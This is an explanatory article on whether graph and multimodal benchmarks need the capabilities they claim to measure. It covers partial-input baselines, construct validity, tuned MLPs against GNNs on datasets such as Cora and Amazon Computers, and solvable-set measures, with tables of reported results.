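# Benchmarks that simple baselines already solve: testing whether a dataset needs the capability it claims to measure

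## What does it mean for a simple baseline to solve a benchmark?

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's responses. Researchers use benchmarks to rank models and to judge whether a field is making progress. Some benchmarks are meant to test whether a model can combine two sources of information, such as the text of a document and its links to other documents, or a photograph and a question about it. On several of these, a model that sees only one source scores nearly as well as a model that sees both. Researchers call a model restricted in this way a partial-input baseline, and they use it to find out how much of a dataset can be solved from one part of the input. When a partial-input baseline does well, a high score from an unrestricted model is weak evidence that the model combined the two sources.

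*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Nobody can observe the reasoning directly, so the score stands in for it. How far the score supports claims about the phenomenon is the benchmark's construct validity, a term from psychological testing, where traits like personality can't be observed directly either. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for the study, and only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

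Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured scores M(F) of a set of models F support an inference I only together with some assumptions A. To infer that a model will do about as well on new items of the same kind, it is enough to assume that the test items are numerous, independent of the model, and drawn independently from one distribution. Inferring a general ability requires more assumptions, including that the problem captures the essential aspects of that ability. A dataset that can be solved from text or links alone can still meet the statistical conditions, and a model that scores 95% on it will then score about 95% on new items. But the score doesn't show that the model combines text and links, because a model could reach 95% using only one of them.

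### Papers and citations, pictures and questions

In machine learning, a graph is a set of nodes and the links between them. In Cora, one of the most used test datasets in graph learning, the nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers and the links are 5,429 citations. Each node has attributes, called features, which in Cora are 1,433 zeros and ones marking which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) gives these three counts. Each paper's label is its subject, and *Graph Signal Processing -- Part III* (2020) lists seven subjects, including neural networks, reinforcement learning and theory. A model learns from papers whose labels are given and has to predict the labels of the others.

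A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network that treats each paper on its own. It passes the word list through a few layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and puts out a subject. On Cora it is a feature-only model, since it never sees a citation. A structure-only model does the reverse and sees the citations without the words. A graph neural network (GNN) takes both. Each node starts from its own features and then repeatedly updates its representation from those of its neighbours. A common form of the update for node i is

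new hᵢ = σ(W₁hᵢ + W₂ Σⱼ hⱼ + b)

where hᵢ is the node's current list of numbers, the sum runs over its neighbours j, W₁ and W₂ are weights that the network learns, b is a learned constant and σ is a simple nonlinear function. With W₂ set to zero the neighbours drop out, and what remains treats every node separately, as an MLP does.

On Cora, the citation links help classify papers by subject. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), which introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used GNN, reported 81.5% accuracy. In *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024) carefully tuned an MLP on the words alone and got 69.4%. Random guessing among the seven subjects would get about 14%, so the words account for most of the improvement over guessing, and the citations add about twelve points.

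The results are quite different on Coauthor Physics, a graph that links physicists who have written papers together. The tuned MLP scored 94.8% and the GCN 92.8%, and only one of the graph methods compared beat the MLP. Katsman and colleagues tuned the MLP themselves but took the graph results from earlier papers, which may have given the MLP a slight advantage. Even so, a score of 95% on Coauthor Physics would not show that a new GNN makes good use of the links.

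This doesn't make the links artificial. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that citations are a reasonable way to connect papers but may still predict a paper's category less well than text similarity does. The problem also extends beyond one or two datasets. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, gathered results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 57.3% of those that reported on Cornell, a small graph of university web pages, the best known MLP outperformed every non-MLP method in the paper.

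A model can also answer some questions about pictures without seeing them. If the question is what colour the banana in a photograph is, the model can answer "yellow" and will usually be right. Running a model on the questions without the pictures is called a blind test.

A close parallel in language is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, makes it false, or leaves it open. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) argued that the task should depend on both sentences, then trained a model on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 pairs, the model scored 69.0%, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Crowdworkers had written each SNLI hypothesis to fit a given label, and their choice of words often predicts that label.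 A shortcut is a pattern like this one, which predicts the answer without the capability the benchmark is meant to test.

### Three small datasets

In a toy case, two sources, A and B, each carry one bit, and the label is also a bit. A and B are independent fair coins, except in the second row of the table, where both copy the label. XOR, in the third row, is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

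| How the label relates to the sources | Best accuracy from A alone | Best accuracy from B alone | Best accuracy from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label equals A | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| A and B are both copies of the label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Label is A XOR B | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the XOR row, the label equals B when A is 0 and the opposite of B when A is 1. A model given only A must therefore guess between two equally likely labels, as must a model given only B, so each scores 50%. A leaderboard that shows only full-input scores would show 100% for all three datasets, even though XOR is the only one on which a perfect score requires a model to combine A and B.

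*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) uses the double-copy and XOR cases as textbook examples of redundancy and synergy, which it measures in bits. It also includes a case where the table is easy to misread. Suppose the label has four values, and A determines one half of the label and B the other. A model given one source scores 50% and a model given both scores 100%, so a perfect score needs both sources. But two separate one-source models that never exchange anything would also get every item right once someone put their answers together.

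Even when a benchmark's labeling rule requires both sources, the choice of items can make the benchmark largely solvable from one. In the XOR example, if A is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 but B is 1 in 90% of items, the label is usually the opposite of A. A model that sees only A and always answers with its opposite scores 90%, while always giving the same answer still scores 50%. The A-only model fails only on the 10% of items where B is 0, so only those items distinguish it from a model that has learned the rule.

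A low baseline score doesn't guarantee quality either. If the label were a third coin, unrelated to A and B, every column would show 50% and the dataset would look very hard while testing nothing. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) argues that how hard a graph dataset is for existing methods is little evidence of its quality, and that the links and features of a good one should contain complementary information relevant to the task.

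### Four claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a feature-only model scores 95% on a graph benchmark and a GNN scores 96%. At least four claims are in play when people argue about such a result:

1. One source is enough to solve the dataset, or nearly all of it.
2. This GNN used only one source.
3. This GNN lacks the ability to combine sources.
4. The dataset needs this particular architecture.

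The baseline's score shows that features suffice for about 95% of the dataset, whatever any other model does with them. Faber, Lu and Wattenhofer (2021) give a clear example in *Should Graph Neural Networks Use Features, Edges, Or Both?* On MAG-CS, a co-authorship graph of computer scientists, a feature-only model solved 92.4% of the test predictions and the best GNN solved 93.3%. A prediction counts as solved if the model gets it right across repeated training runs more often than guessing would explain. These results are good evidence that MAG-CS barely needs its links, but they don't show what the GNN did with those links.

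A GNN may well use links it has no need for. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, built a task in which the label depends only on the sum of the node features, and gave each example random links that carry no information. A GNN trained with these links reached 94.5% accuracy. The same architecture, trained with the links removed, reached 97.5%. The first network could have matched the second by setting its neighbour weights, the W₂ above, to zero. It did not, and the useless links cost it three points. So here is a dataset that features alone solve and a model that nonetheless let the links sway it. (Some GNNs do not even have the option: the original GCN applies the same weights to a node and to its neighbours, so it cannot switch the neighbours off separately.)

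Showing whether a model is *able* to combine sources takes another kind of evidence. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) describes a test using RoBERTa, a language model, trained on SNLI and a related dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger picked test items that a weaker model had got right, either one that saw only part of the input or a simple word-counting one, and rewrote the context by hand so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis; in the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that had learned to rely on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

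Across 600 such edits, the full-input model mostly followed the new context. Its accuracy was between 75% and 90% for seven of the eight kinds of label change. For the eighth, from "leaves it open" to "makes it true", accuracy was only 42%, well below the "above 70%" given in the paper's summary. The result still contradicts the claim that training on a dataset full of shortcuts always leaves a model unable to use context. But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that models with the full input may still rely on one part of it, depending on the task and the data.

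Papers that propose new models have most at stake in the claim about architecture, but a task can need both sources without needing a complicated model. XOR needs both of its bits, yet a table with four rows computes it. On Cora, a model needs the citations to do better than the words alone allow, but it can use them without learning to exchange messages between neighbours. For example, label propagation spreads labels, or a model's guesses at them, along the links. *A Graph Convolutional Network Composition Framework for Semi-supervised Classification* (2020) compared the two approaches using 941 labelled papers, more than the usual Cora test provides. The GCN scored 87.2%, an MLP with label propagation 87.7%, and a linear model with label propagation 86.7%. These differences are no larger than the ordinary variation between data splits. A GCN's good score on Cora is therefore decent evidence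 that it uses the citations, but poor evidence that using them requires a GCN.

A dataset can also require both links and node features yet defeat the architectures built to combine them. In *Graph Label Alignment*, Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2026) constructed a graph counterpart of XOR, which they call Twins. The task is to classify whole graphs. Every class has the same links and the same mix of node features, with a third of the nodes assigned to each of three types. The classes differ only in which nodes get which type. In one class the placement is random; in another it depends on the nodes' positions in the graph, such as how central they are. A model that sees only the links or only the features can do no better than guess. Standard GNNs that pool all their nodes into a single summary also stayed near random guessing, as did GPS, a graph transformer that lets distant nodes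 attend to one another. Akula and colleagues suspect the pooling step, which can lose the information about which feature was where.

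## How are feature-only and structure-only baselines built, and what makes them fair?

To build a partial-input baseline, a researcher removes one source from the dataset and trains a new model on what is left. A quicker test is to take a model already trained on both sources and hide one at test time, for example by deleting the links. The two tests can disagree completely. In the toy dataset where A and B are both copies of the label, a model trained on both may learn to use A and ignore B. Hiding A then drops its accuracy to 50%, which makes A look indispensable, yet a new model trained on B alone scores 100%. Retraining measures how well a model can predict the label from the remaining source, whereas hiding a source roughly measures how much one trained model relies on it. The second measure is rough because the model may also fail on inputs unlike its training data. All the baselines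 in this section come from retraining.

### Removing the links

The standard feature-only model for node classification is an MLP. Logistic regression is simpler, with a single weighted sum of the features for each class. An MLP's hyperparameters include the width of its layers, the learning rate, and the strength of regularisation, which helps keep the network from memorising its training nodes. Researchers tune these by trying many combinations and keeping the one that scores best on a validation set, a group of labelled nodes outside both the training and the test data.

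Some benchmarks ask for one label per graph, such as whether a molecule has some property. Graphs differ in size, so an MLP first needs a summary of fixed length. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) built two such baselines. The simpler one counts the nodes of each type and passes the counts to a small MLP, so a ring and a chain made of the same atoms give the MLP the same input. The other puts each node's features through a small network, adds up the outputs and classifies the sum.

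Errica and colleagues compared these baselines with five GNNs on nine datasets. They split each dataset into ten parts and used each part in turn as the test set. For each test set, they chose hyperparameters on a tenth of the remaining data, then trained the chosen model three times and averaged the results. All models got the same splits and the same node features, and the comparison took more than 47,000 training runs. They took this care because, of the four GNNs with published graph-classification results, only one had a paper that clearly reported test accuracy. The paper on GIN, a GNN that sums over neighbours, reported validation accuracy, which tends to be too high because researchers choose the settings that maximise it.

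On three of the four chemical datasets, no GNN beat the baseline. PROTEINS has only three node types, so the baseline's only input for each protein was three counts, yet it scored 75.8% against 73.7% for the best GNN. The baseline also led by 78.4% to 76.6% on D&D, another protein dataset, and by 65.2% to 59.6% on ENZYMES, which has six classes. Accuracy varied between test parts by around three to six points, so the baseline may not be better than the GNNs, but these results show no sign that the links helped. On NCI1, the fourth dataset, GIN beat the baseline by 80.0% to 69.8%.

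As further evidence that classifying NCI1 molecules requires their links, Errica and colleagues trained a very large baseline without safeguards against memorising. It fitted only about 67% of its training data, while GIN fitted nearly all of it. But atom counts must allow more than 67% accuracy, since the tuned baseline exceeded that on molecules it had never seen. The ten-point gap on test data is therefore stronger evidence.

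When the baseline scores about the same as the GNNs, either the task does not need the links or these GNNs failed to use them. Although their scores fit either explanation, Errica and colleagues favoured the second for the chemical datasets, because chemists know that structure correlates with molecular properties.

### Removing the features

A GNN becomes a structure-only model if every node gets the same feature, such as the number 1, because all the differences between nodes then come from the links. After one round of summing over neighbours, a node's representation reflects how many neighbours it has. After two rounds, it also reflects how many neighbours those neighbours have.

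This works only if the GNN adds neighbours up or otherwise takes their number into account, because the average of any number of ones is one. The trap shows in Errica and colleagues' results on five social datasets whose nodes have no attributes. On REDDIT-5K, a set of discussion graphs with five classes, GIN scored 53.8% from identical features. DGCNN, which averages over neighbours, scored 35.7%. That is level with the 35.1% of the pooled baseline, which adds up identical values and so can learn only how many nodes a graph has. Once each node's number of links was part of its features, DGCNN rose to 49.2%. Anyone who had used DGCNN as the structure-only baseline would have concluded that the links hold almost nothing. (Size alone is not always useless, either. On the two-class REDDIT-BINARY it was enough for 72.1%.)

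A researcher can also compute statistics directly from the links, without a GNN. The simplest is a node's degree, the number of links it has. Using degrees as features raised the pooled baseline's score on IMDB-BINARY from 50.7% to 70.8%, against 71.2% for the best GNN. On IMDB-MULTI, the baseline's 49.1% was the highest score. So on these two film datasets, degrees alone predicted the labels about as well as the five GNNs did using the whole graph. On COLLAB, the baseline reached 70.2% but was still more than five points behind GIN. Errica and colleagues left other statistics to later work, including the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a node's neighbours link to each other.

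For node labels within one large graph, the classic structure-only method is label propagation. Nodes with known labels keep them, every other node takes the average of its neighbours' current estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) compared it with feature-only models and GNNs, using 20 labelled nodes per class. On Cora, label propagation scored 74.4%, a feature-only MLP 58.2% and a GCN 81.5%. On Coauthor CS, a co-authorship graph of computer scientists, the MLP did better than label propagation, scoring 88.3% to its 73.6%. A benchmark needs both kinds of baseline, because it can look harder than it is when tested with only one.

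Label propagation assumes homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. LINK, another structure-only method, does without that assumption. It is logistic regression on a node's list of neighbours, and its score for node u and class k is

score(u, k) = Σᵥ W(k, v), summed over the neighbours v of u

where W(k, v) is a learned weight for how strongly a link to node v points to class k. Lim, Hohne and colleagues, in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021), explain why this can work for predicting gender in a social network. People's friends are often of both genders, so a friend's gender is a poor guide. But some people have friends mostly of one gender, and a link to such a person is informative whatever that person's own gender is. On Penn94, a Facebook network, ordinary label propagation scored 63.2% and LINK 80.8%.

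LINK did even better on two datasets where the label is a date. On arXiv-year, a citation graph with five classes of publication year, it scored 54.0%. The best existing GNN, which also used the papers' features, scored 51.8%, and an MLP on the features scored 36.7%. On snap-patents, LINK scored 60.4%, the best GNN 52.2% and the MLP 31.3%, although memory limits ruled out some of the GNN settings. If Lim and colleagues had run only the MLP as a baseline, the GNNs' lead over it would have looked like a success in combining features with links.

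### Simple models that use both sources

A baseline can also use both features and structure with a simpler architecture. This tests whether a task needs a GNN, but single-source baselines are still needed to test whether it needs both sources.

Lim and colleagues designed LINKX as a simple method for large graphs without homophily, and it can also serve as a baseline of this kind. One small network turns a node's list of neighbours into a vector h_A, a second turns its features into a vector h_X, and a third makes the prediction from a mixture of the two:

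prediction = MLP(σ(W[h_A ; h_X] + h_A + h_X))

The square brackets denote concatenation of the two vectors. The separate terms h_A and h_X let the model rely on one source when the other doesn't help. LINKX passes no messages between nodes, yet it matched or beat every GNN on all six datasets in the main comparison.

Comparing LINKX with its two halves, the features-only MLP and the links-only LINK, also shows how much features and links each add. On genius, the task is to find marked accounts on a social network, and results are given in ROC AUC, a ranking score on which random guessing gets 50. The MLP scored 86.7, LINK 73.6, LINKX 90.8 and the best GNN 90.6, so features and links both helped, but message passing gave no further gain. On arXiv-year, LINKX scored 56.0%, two points above LINK, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the links.

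Another method, Correct and Smooth, starts with an MLP or linear model trained on features alone. It compares the predictions for the training nodes with the known labels, spreads the errors along the links to adjust the predictions for nearby nodes, then smooths the adjusted predictions by label propagation. In Lim and colleagues' tests on Pokec, a social network with 1.6 million users, a version that reaches two links away scored 81.7%, against 81.1% for the best existing GNN. In *GraphLand*, Bazhenov and Platonov (2024) found that gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tabular data, can sometimes be very strong baselines on graphs from industry if they get extra input features computed from the graph.

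### The MLP on Amazon Computers

Amazon Computers is a graph of products, with links between those that customers often buy together. For several years, its published scores were 44.9% for an MLP and 82.6% for a GCN, a gap that overstated the benefit of using the graph. Shchur and colleagues, who reported both scores, ran the same hyperparameter search for every model and set the same limit on the number of weights. But they chose the settings that worked best on two citation graphs, Cora and CiteSeer, and used them on every other dataset. In the same table, logistic regression, which is an MLP without its hidden layer, scored 64.1% on the same features. The features and the same training labels were therefore enough to close at least 19 points of the gap.

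Katsman and colleagues used an automated search to tune an MLP separately on each dataset. On Amazon Computers, the MLP reached 82.6%, the same as the published GCN. The table shows this result and those for four other datasets. Its last column comes from a different experiment in the same paper, in which they trained and tuned their own GCN.

| Dataset | Earlier MLP | Tuned MLP | GCN from earlier papers | Tuned MLP against their own GCN |
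|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Computers | 44.9% | 82.6% | 82.6% | GCN ahead by less than 6 points |
| Coauthor CS | 88.3% | 92.8% | 91.1% | MLP ahead |
| Coauthor Physics | 88.9% | 94.8% | 92.8% | level |
| PubMed | 74.2% | 86.8% | 78.8% | level |
| Cora | 61.6% | 69.4% | 81.3% | GCN ahead by 15–20 points |

The PubMed row is implausible. If the tuned MLP scored 86.8% and their own GCN matched it, that GCN scored about eight points higher than the GCN from earlier papers. Tuning is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Katsman and colleagues describe the gains from retuning the GCN on Amazon Computers and Cora as slight, and none of the GNNs that Shchur and colleagues tuned averaged more than 78.7% on PubMed.

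The more likely explanation is that the new models were trained on more labels. Most of the older GNN scores come via *Towards Deeper Graph Neural Networks* (2020), which used 20 labelled nodes per class, or 60 of PubMed's 19,717 papers. Katsman and colleagues do not state in the main text or appendix how many labels their MLP had. The Cora row also suggests more labels, because a gap of 15 to 20 points would put their GCN at 84% or higher. In *Towards Deeper Graph Neural Networks*, a GCN needed 100 labels per class to reach 84.7% on Cora.

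The number of training labels strongly affects a baseline's score. An MLP on Cora scored 30.3% with one label per class, 59.8% with 20 and 65.4% with 50. Researchers still use very different amounts. *Graph Transductive Sharpening* (2026) trains on 20 labels per class for Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, but on 60% of all nodes for the Amazon and Coauthor graphs. For Amazon Computers, that is about 8,000 labels, compared with 200 under the older convention of 20 per class.

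So the tuned MLP's scores can't safely be compared with the GNN scores printed beside them, including the 94.8% against 92.8% on Coauthor Physics. The table's last column avoids this problem, because Katsman and colleagues trained both models themselves, presumably on the same nodes. It still supports their main claim for PubMed and the two Coauthor graphs, and Ritzert lists the same three among the datasets where graph methods in the wider literature bring no benefit over MLPs. It weakens the claim for Amazon Computers, where the links do seem to matter, since the GCN scores almost six points above the MLP's 82.6% and so makes about a third fewer errors.

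### Do the features contain the graph?

That last column is from what Katsman and colleagues call a feature study. They made seven copies of Amazon Computers with the same links but different numbers of features, from the first 100 to the first 700 of 767, and tuned an MLP and a GCN on each. With 100 features, the GCN scored above 85% and the MLP trailed by more than 30 points. As features were added, the GCN barely improved and the MLP closed most of the gap. The MLP matched the GCN at about 7,000 features on Coauthor Physics and overtook it at about 5,000 on Coauthor CS. On Cora, the control, the gap stayed at 15 to 20 points for every copy with more than 600 features.

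Katsman and colleagues conclude that the features "leak" graph information. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that the later features and the links are largely redundant for predicting the label, like the two copies in the toy dataset. This could happen because the features reveal which products are linked, or because features and links are each related to the product's category but not otherwise to each other. To tell these apart, one would have to check how well the features predict the links, and on these seven datasets the study measured only how well the features predict the labels. The difference hardly matters for someone choosing a benchmark, since the features account for most of the accuracy either way.

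### Graphs on which the MLP fails

*Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks* (Dwivedi, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) introduced two datasets of artificial graphs that leave an MLP almost nothing to learn from. The graphs are random, and the chance of a link between two nodes depends on the groups they belong to. In PATTERN the model must find the nodes of a planted subgraph, and in CLUSTER it must sort the nodes into six communities. With about 100,000 weights each, the MLP scored 50.5% on PATTERN and the GCN 63.9%, and on CLUSTER they scored 21.0% and 53.4%. The best models of the time scored 86.5% on PATTERN and 76.1% on CLUSTER.

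Guessing scores 50% on PATTERN and 16.7% on CLUSTER. The MLP scored about 21% on CLUSTER because the node features include a few of the labels. In each CLUSTER graph, one node per community carries its community's number as a feature, and all the other nodes are blank. The graphs average 117 nodes, so a model that reads off the six given labels and guesses the rest will score about 21%, and better tuning could not have raised the MLP's score above that.

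The MLP's failure on PATTERN is informative only because some GNNs succeeded. GraphSAGE, another widely used GNN, also scored 50.5%. If Dwivedi and colleagues had tested no other GNN, their results would not have distinguished PATTERN from a dataset with random labels.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Amazon Computers shows that equal treatment is not enough if the settings suit some other dataset. Each model needs its own tuning on each dataset, with the same effort. *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*, by Luan, Lu and colleagues, lists lack of hyperparameter tuning first among evaluation pitfalls. *Cost-Sensitive Neighborhood Aggregation for Heterophilous Graphs* (2026) comes close to the comparison needed. It ran an MLP and six existing GNNs on the same ten random splits, tuned each model's learning rate and layer width over the same values, chose the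 best version by validation accuracy, and evaluated it once on the test set. But the paper's new model got one extra setting to tune, and all models used the same fixed number of layers and amount of dropout (a safeguard against memorising), which may suit some models better than others.

Using the same number of training labels does not make two scores comparable either. Shchur and colleagues trained a GCN on PubMed with the customary split into training and test nodes and got 79.0%. With another random split of the same size, they got 69.5%. Changing the split also changed the best model on Cora from GAT, a GNN that weights neighbours by attention, to GCN. A baseline and a GNN therefore have to use the same splits, preferably many of them.

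Scores should be reported alongside the chance level, stating which chance level is used. In the genius dataset, about 80% of the accounts belong to one class, so a model that always predicts that class is right about 80% of the time. Lim and colleagues therefore used ROC AUC for this dataset instead of accuracy.

The hardest condition to check is that the baseline cannot use the source that was supposed to be removed. Node degrees are an obvious case. They are listed among a node's features but come from the links, so an MLP that uses them is no longer feature-only. A less obvious case appears in Dwivedi and colleagues' benchmark, which turns MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, into graphs. Each node is a small patch of an image, with the patch's position and brightness as features. The MLP scored 95.3% on these graphs and the GCN 90.7%, although the paper describes the MLP's scores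 as consistently low. The links depend on the patches' positions, which the MLP already receives as features.

Links can also enter a feature-only baseline through its training targets. *Enhancing Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trained an MLP on Cora to imitate a GNN's predictions (distillation), and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 87.7%. The MLP uses only the words in a paper to classify it, but the GNN used citations to compute the targets it learned from. Its 87.7% is therefore not evidence that the words alone are enough.

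## How many test items can be solved from one source alone?

Even a well-tuned baseline's overall accuracy doesn't show which test items need both features and structure. If a feature-only model and a GNN both score 80%, they may get the same items right or different ones. Faber and colleagues therefore checked whether a feature-only model, a structure-only model and a GNN could each solve each test item (a node or a whole graph). An item is baseline-solvable if at least one of the two restricted models solves it.

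### Solvable sets

Faber and colleagues trained each model 100 times on the same data with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, and counted how often each item came out right. A model that guesses among c classes is right with probability 1/c in each run, so its number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. An item counts as solved if guessing would produce that many right answers with a probability of at most 0.001:

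P(Binomial(100, 1/c) ≥ number of right answers) ≤ 0.001

The cutoff falls as the number of classes rises. By this formula, a model has to be right on an item in 66 of the 100 runs when there are two classes, 49 when there are three, 27 when there are seven and 16 when there are fifteen. The items that pass form the model's solvable set, S(M).

Faber and colleagues argued against the simpler method of averaging accuracy over the runs, because an average hides how consistently a model gets each item right and depends on the number of classes. Coin-flipping, for example, already scores 50% on a two-class task.

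Their feature-only model was an MLP with three layers. Their structure-only model was a GNN that received the number 1 as every node's feature, and they kept whichever kind of message passing worked best on each dataset. With F for the feature-only model, L for the links-only model and P for all test items, they defined two measures of a dataset:

FandE = |S(F) ∩ S(L)| / |P|

ForE = |S(F) ∪ S(L)| / |P|

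FandE ("features and edges", edges being another word for links) is the share of items that both baselines solve. ForE ("features or edges") is the share that at least one of them solves. (The paper prints the intersection sign in the formula for ForE too, but its text and results use the union.)

A third measure, GaP ("GNNs and its Parts"), describes a GNN, G, and consists of three ratios:

- kept from features = |S(G) ∩ S(F)| / |S(F)|
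- kept from links = |S(G) ∩ S(L)| / |S(L)|
- added = |S(G) ∩ U| / |U|, where U is the set of items that neither baseline solves

A GNN that combined its sources perfectly would score 1 on the first two. Faber and colleagues expected even a good model to score below 1 on the third, because some labels are wrong.

### From MAG-CS to Cora

MAG-CS is the paper's name for Coauthor CS, which Shchur and colleagues built from 18,333 authors. The features are the keywords of each author's papers, and the label is the author's most active field, out of 15. A model that uses only the keywords solves 92.4% of the test items, and one that uses only the links solves 13.6%. Both solve 12.9% of the items (FandE), close to the 12.6% expected if the two sets were independent (0.924 × 0.136). At least one of them solves 93.2% (ForE), and the best GNN solves 93.3%. The links-only model therefore adds less than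 one point to the keywords, and only about 7% of the items are left on which a new model could show that it combines the two.

The table shows the percentage of test items solved for each of the thirteen datasets. The task is to label each node in the first eight datasets and each graph in the last five.

| Dataset | Features | Links | Both (FandE) | Either (ForE) | Best GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
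| Cora | 58.6 | 34.6 | 19.2 | 74.0 | 82.8 |
| CiteSeer | 54.4 | 41.2 | 23.5 | 72.1 | 69.9 |
| PubMed | 69.3 | 40.7 | 24.6 | 85.4 | 77.9 |
| Amazon Photo | 77.7 | 28.6 | 17.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |
| Amazon Computers | 65.2 | 39.1 | 23.5 | 80.8 | 80.9 |
| MAG-Physics | 91.5 | 50.7 | 47.5 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| MAG-CS | 92.4 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 65.8 | 41.1 | 28.1 | 78.8 | 72.6 |
| Mutag | 45.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
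| Enzymes | 40.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 65.0 |
| Proteins | 60.7 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 61.6 |
| IMDB-M | 26.0 | 29.3 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Reddit-B | 76.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 77.0 |

Cora is the clearest contrast to MAG-CS. Its ForE is 74.0% and its best GNN solves 82.8%, so there must be papers that only a model with both sources classifies reliably. The net gain of about nine points understates how many. According to the GaP results, a GCN solves 70.4% of the papers that neither baseline solves. These papers make up 26% of the test set, so solving them adds about 18 points. If the GCN solves about as many papers overall as the best GNN, it must also miss papers that at least one baseline solves, about 9 or 10% of the test set. The assumption is fairly safe because the study's seven GNN variants, from four architectures, solve nearly the same items.

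On graph classification, the GNNs add almost nothing beyond the two baselines, except on Enzymes, where the task is to distinguish six kinds of enzyme. Faber and colleagues suspected that the reason was the GNNs' final step, which sums all the node representations into one. The results also call for caution because the test sets are small. The reported shares are consistent with test sets of about a tenth of each dataset, which would be 20 molecules for Mutag and 112 proteins for Proteins. If so, the ten-point gap between features and links on Mutag is two molecules, and the GNN's lead over ForE on Enzymes is seven graphs out of 60. In the comparison by Errica and colleagues, a pooled feature-only baseline did better than every GNN on Enzymes.

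### The union is an oracle

On CiteSeer, PubMed and the larger citation graph OGBN-Arxiv, ForE is higher than the best GNN's share by 2.2, 7.5 and 6.2 points, respectively. No real model achieves ForE, because scoring 85.4% on PubMed, for example, would require being told which of the two baselines to believe for each paper. The gaps therefore don't show that a GNN throws away information that the two simpler models have between them.

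On PubMed, the links-only model adds 16.1% of all papers to those the features already solve, but it fails on 59.3% of all papers. Using its answer for every paper would gain those 16.1 points and lose 44.7 points that the features solve. Any net gain therefore depends on knowing when to trust the links-only model, and if it tends to give the same answer for every paper, that requires already knowing the label.

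In an extreme case, if seven models ignored their input and each always named a different one of Cora's seven subjects, one of them would be right on each paper. Their ForE would be 100%, and the dataset would look as if it required no capability. A high ForE is therefore good evidence against a dataset only when one baseline supplies nearly all of it, as the features do on the two MAG graphs. A GNN that beats ForE, as on Cora, is much more informative than one that falls short of it.

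### A model that always gives the same answer

The null hypothesis that a model without information is right with probability 1/c causes a more basic problem. A model that has learned nothing from its input and always answers with the most common class is right on every item of that class in all 100 runs, so those items count as solved. Its solvable share then equals the class's share of the test items, when it should be zero.

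Faber and colleagues do not report which answers their baselines gave, so we can only infer whether this happened by comparing the solved shares with the class sizes. *Graph Decipher* (2022) lists the number of nodes per class for the node datasets, and *Graph Kernels* (2019), a survey, gives the ratio of the smallest to the largest class for the graph datasets. These figures describe whole datasets, and the class shares in a test set may differ by a few percentage points.

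| Dataset | Solved from links | Largest class |
|---|---|---|
| MAG-Physics | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| PubMed | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| Amazon Computers | 39.1% | 37.5% |
| Cora | 34.6% | 30.2% |
| Amazon Photo | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| CiteSeer | 41.2% | 21.2% |
| MAG-CS | 13.6% | 22.6% |
| Proteins | 64.3% | 59.5% |
| Mutag | 55.0% | 66.4% |
| IMDB-M | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| Reddit-B | 77.5% | 50.0% |

On MAG-Physics, PubMed and Amazon Computers, the links-only share is within two points of the largest class's share, so a model that always named the largest class would produce nearly the same figures. CiteSeer's links-only share is further from that of its largest class, but it could come from a model that alternates between two answers. With six classes the cutoff is 30 runs, so a model that names one class in half its runs and another in the other half solves every item in both classes. CiteSeer's two largest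 classes hold 41.3% of its papers, so a model that alternated between them would score close to the 41.2% in the table, though the match may be a coincidence.

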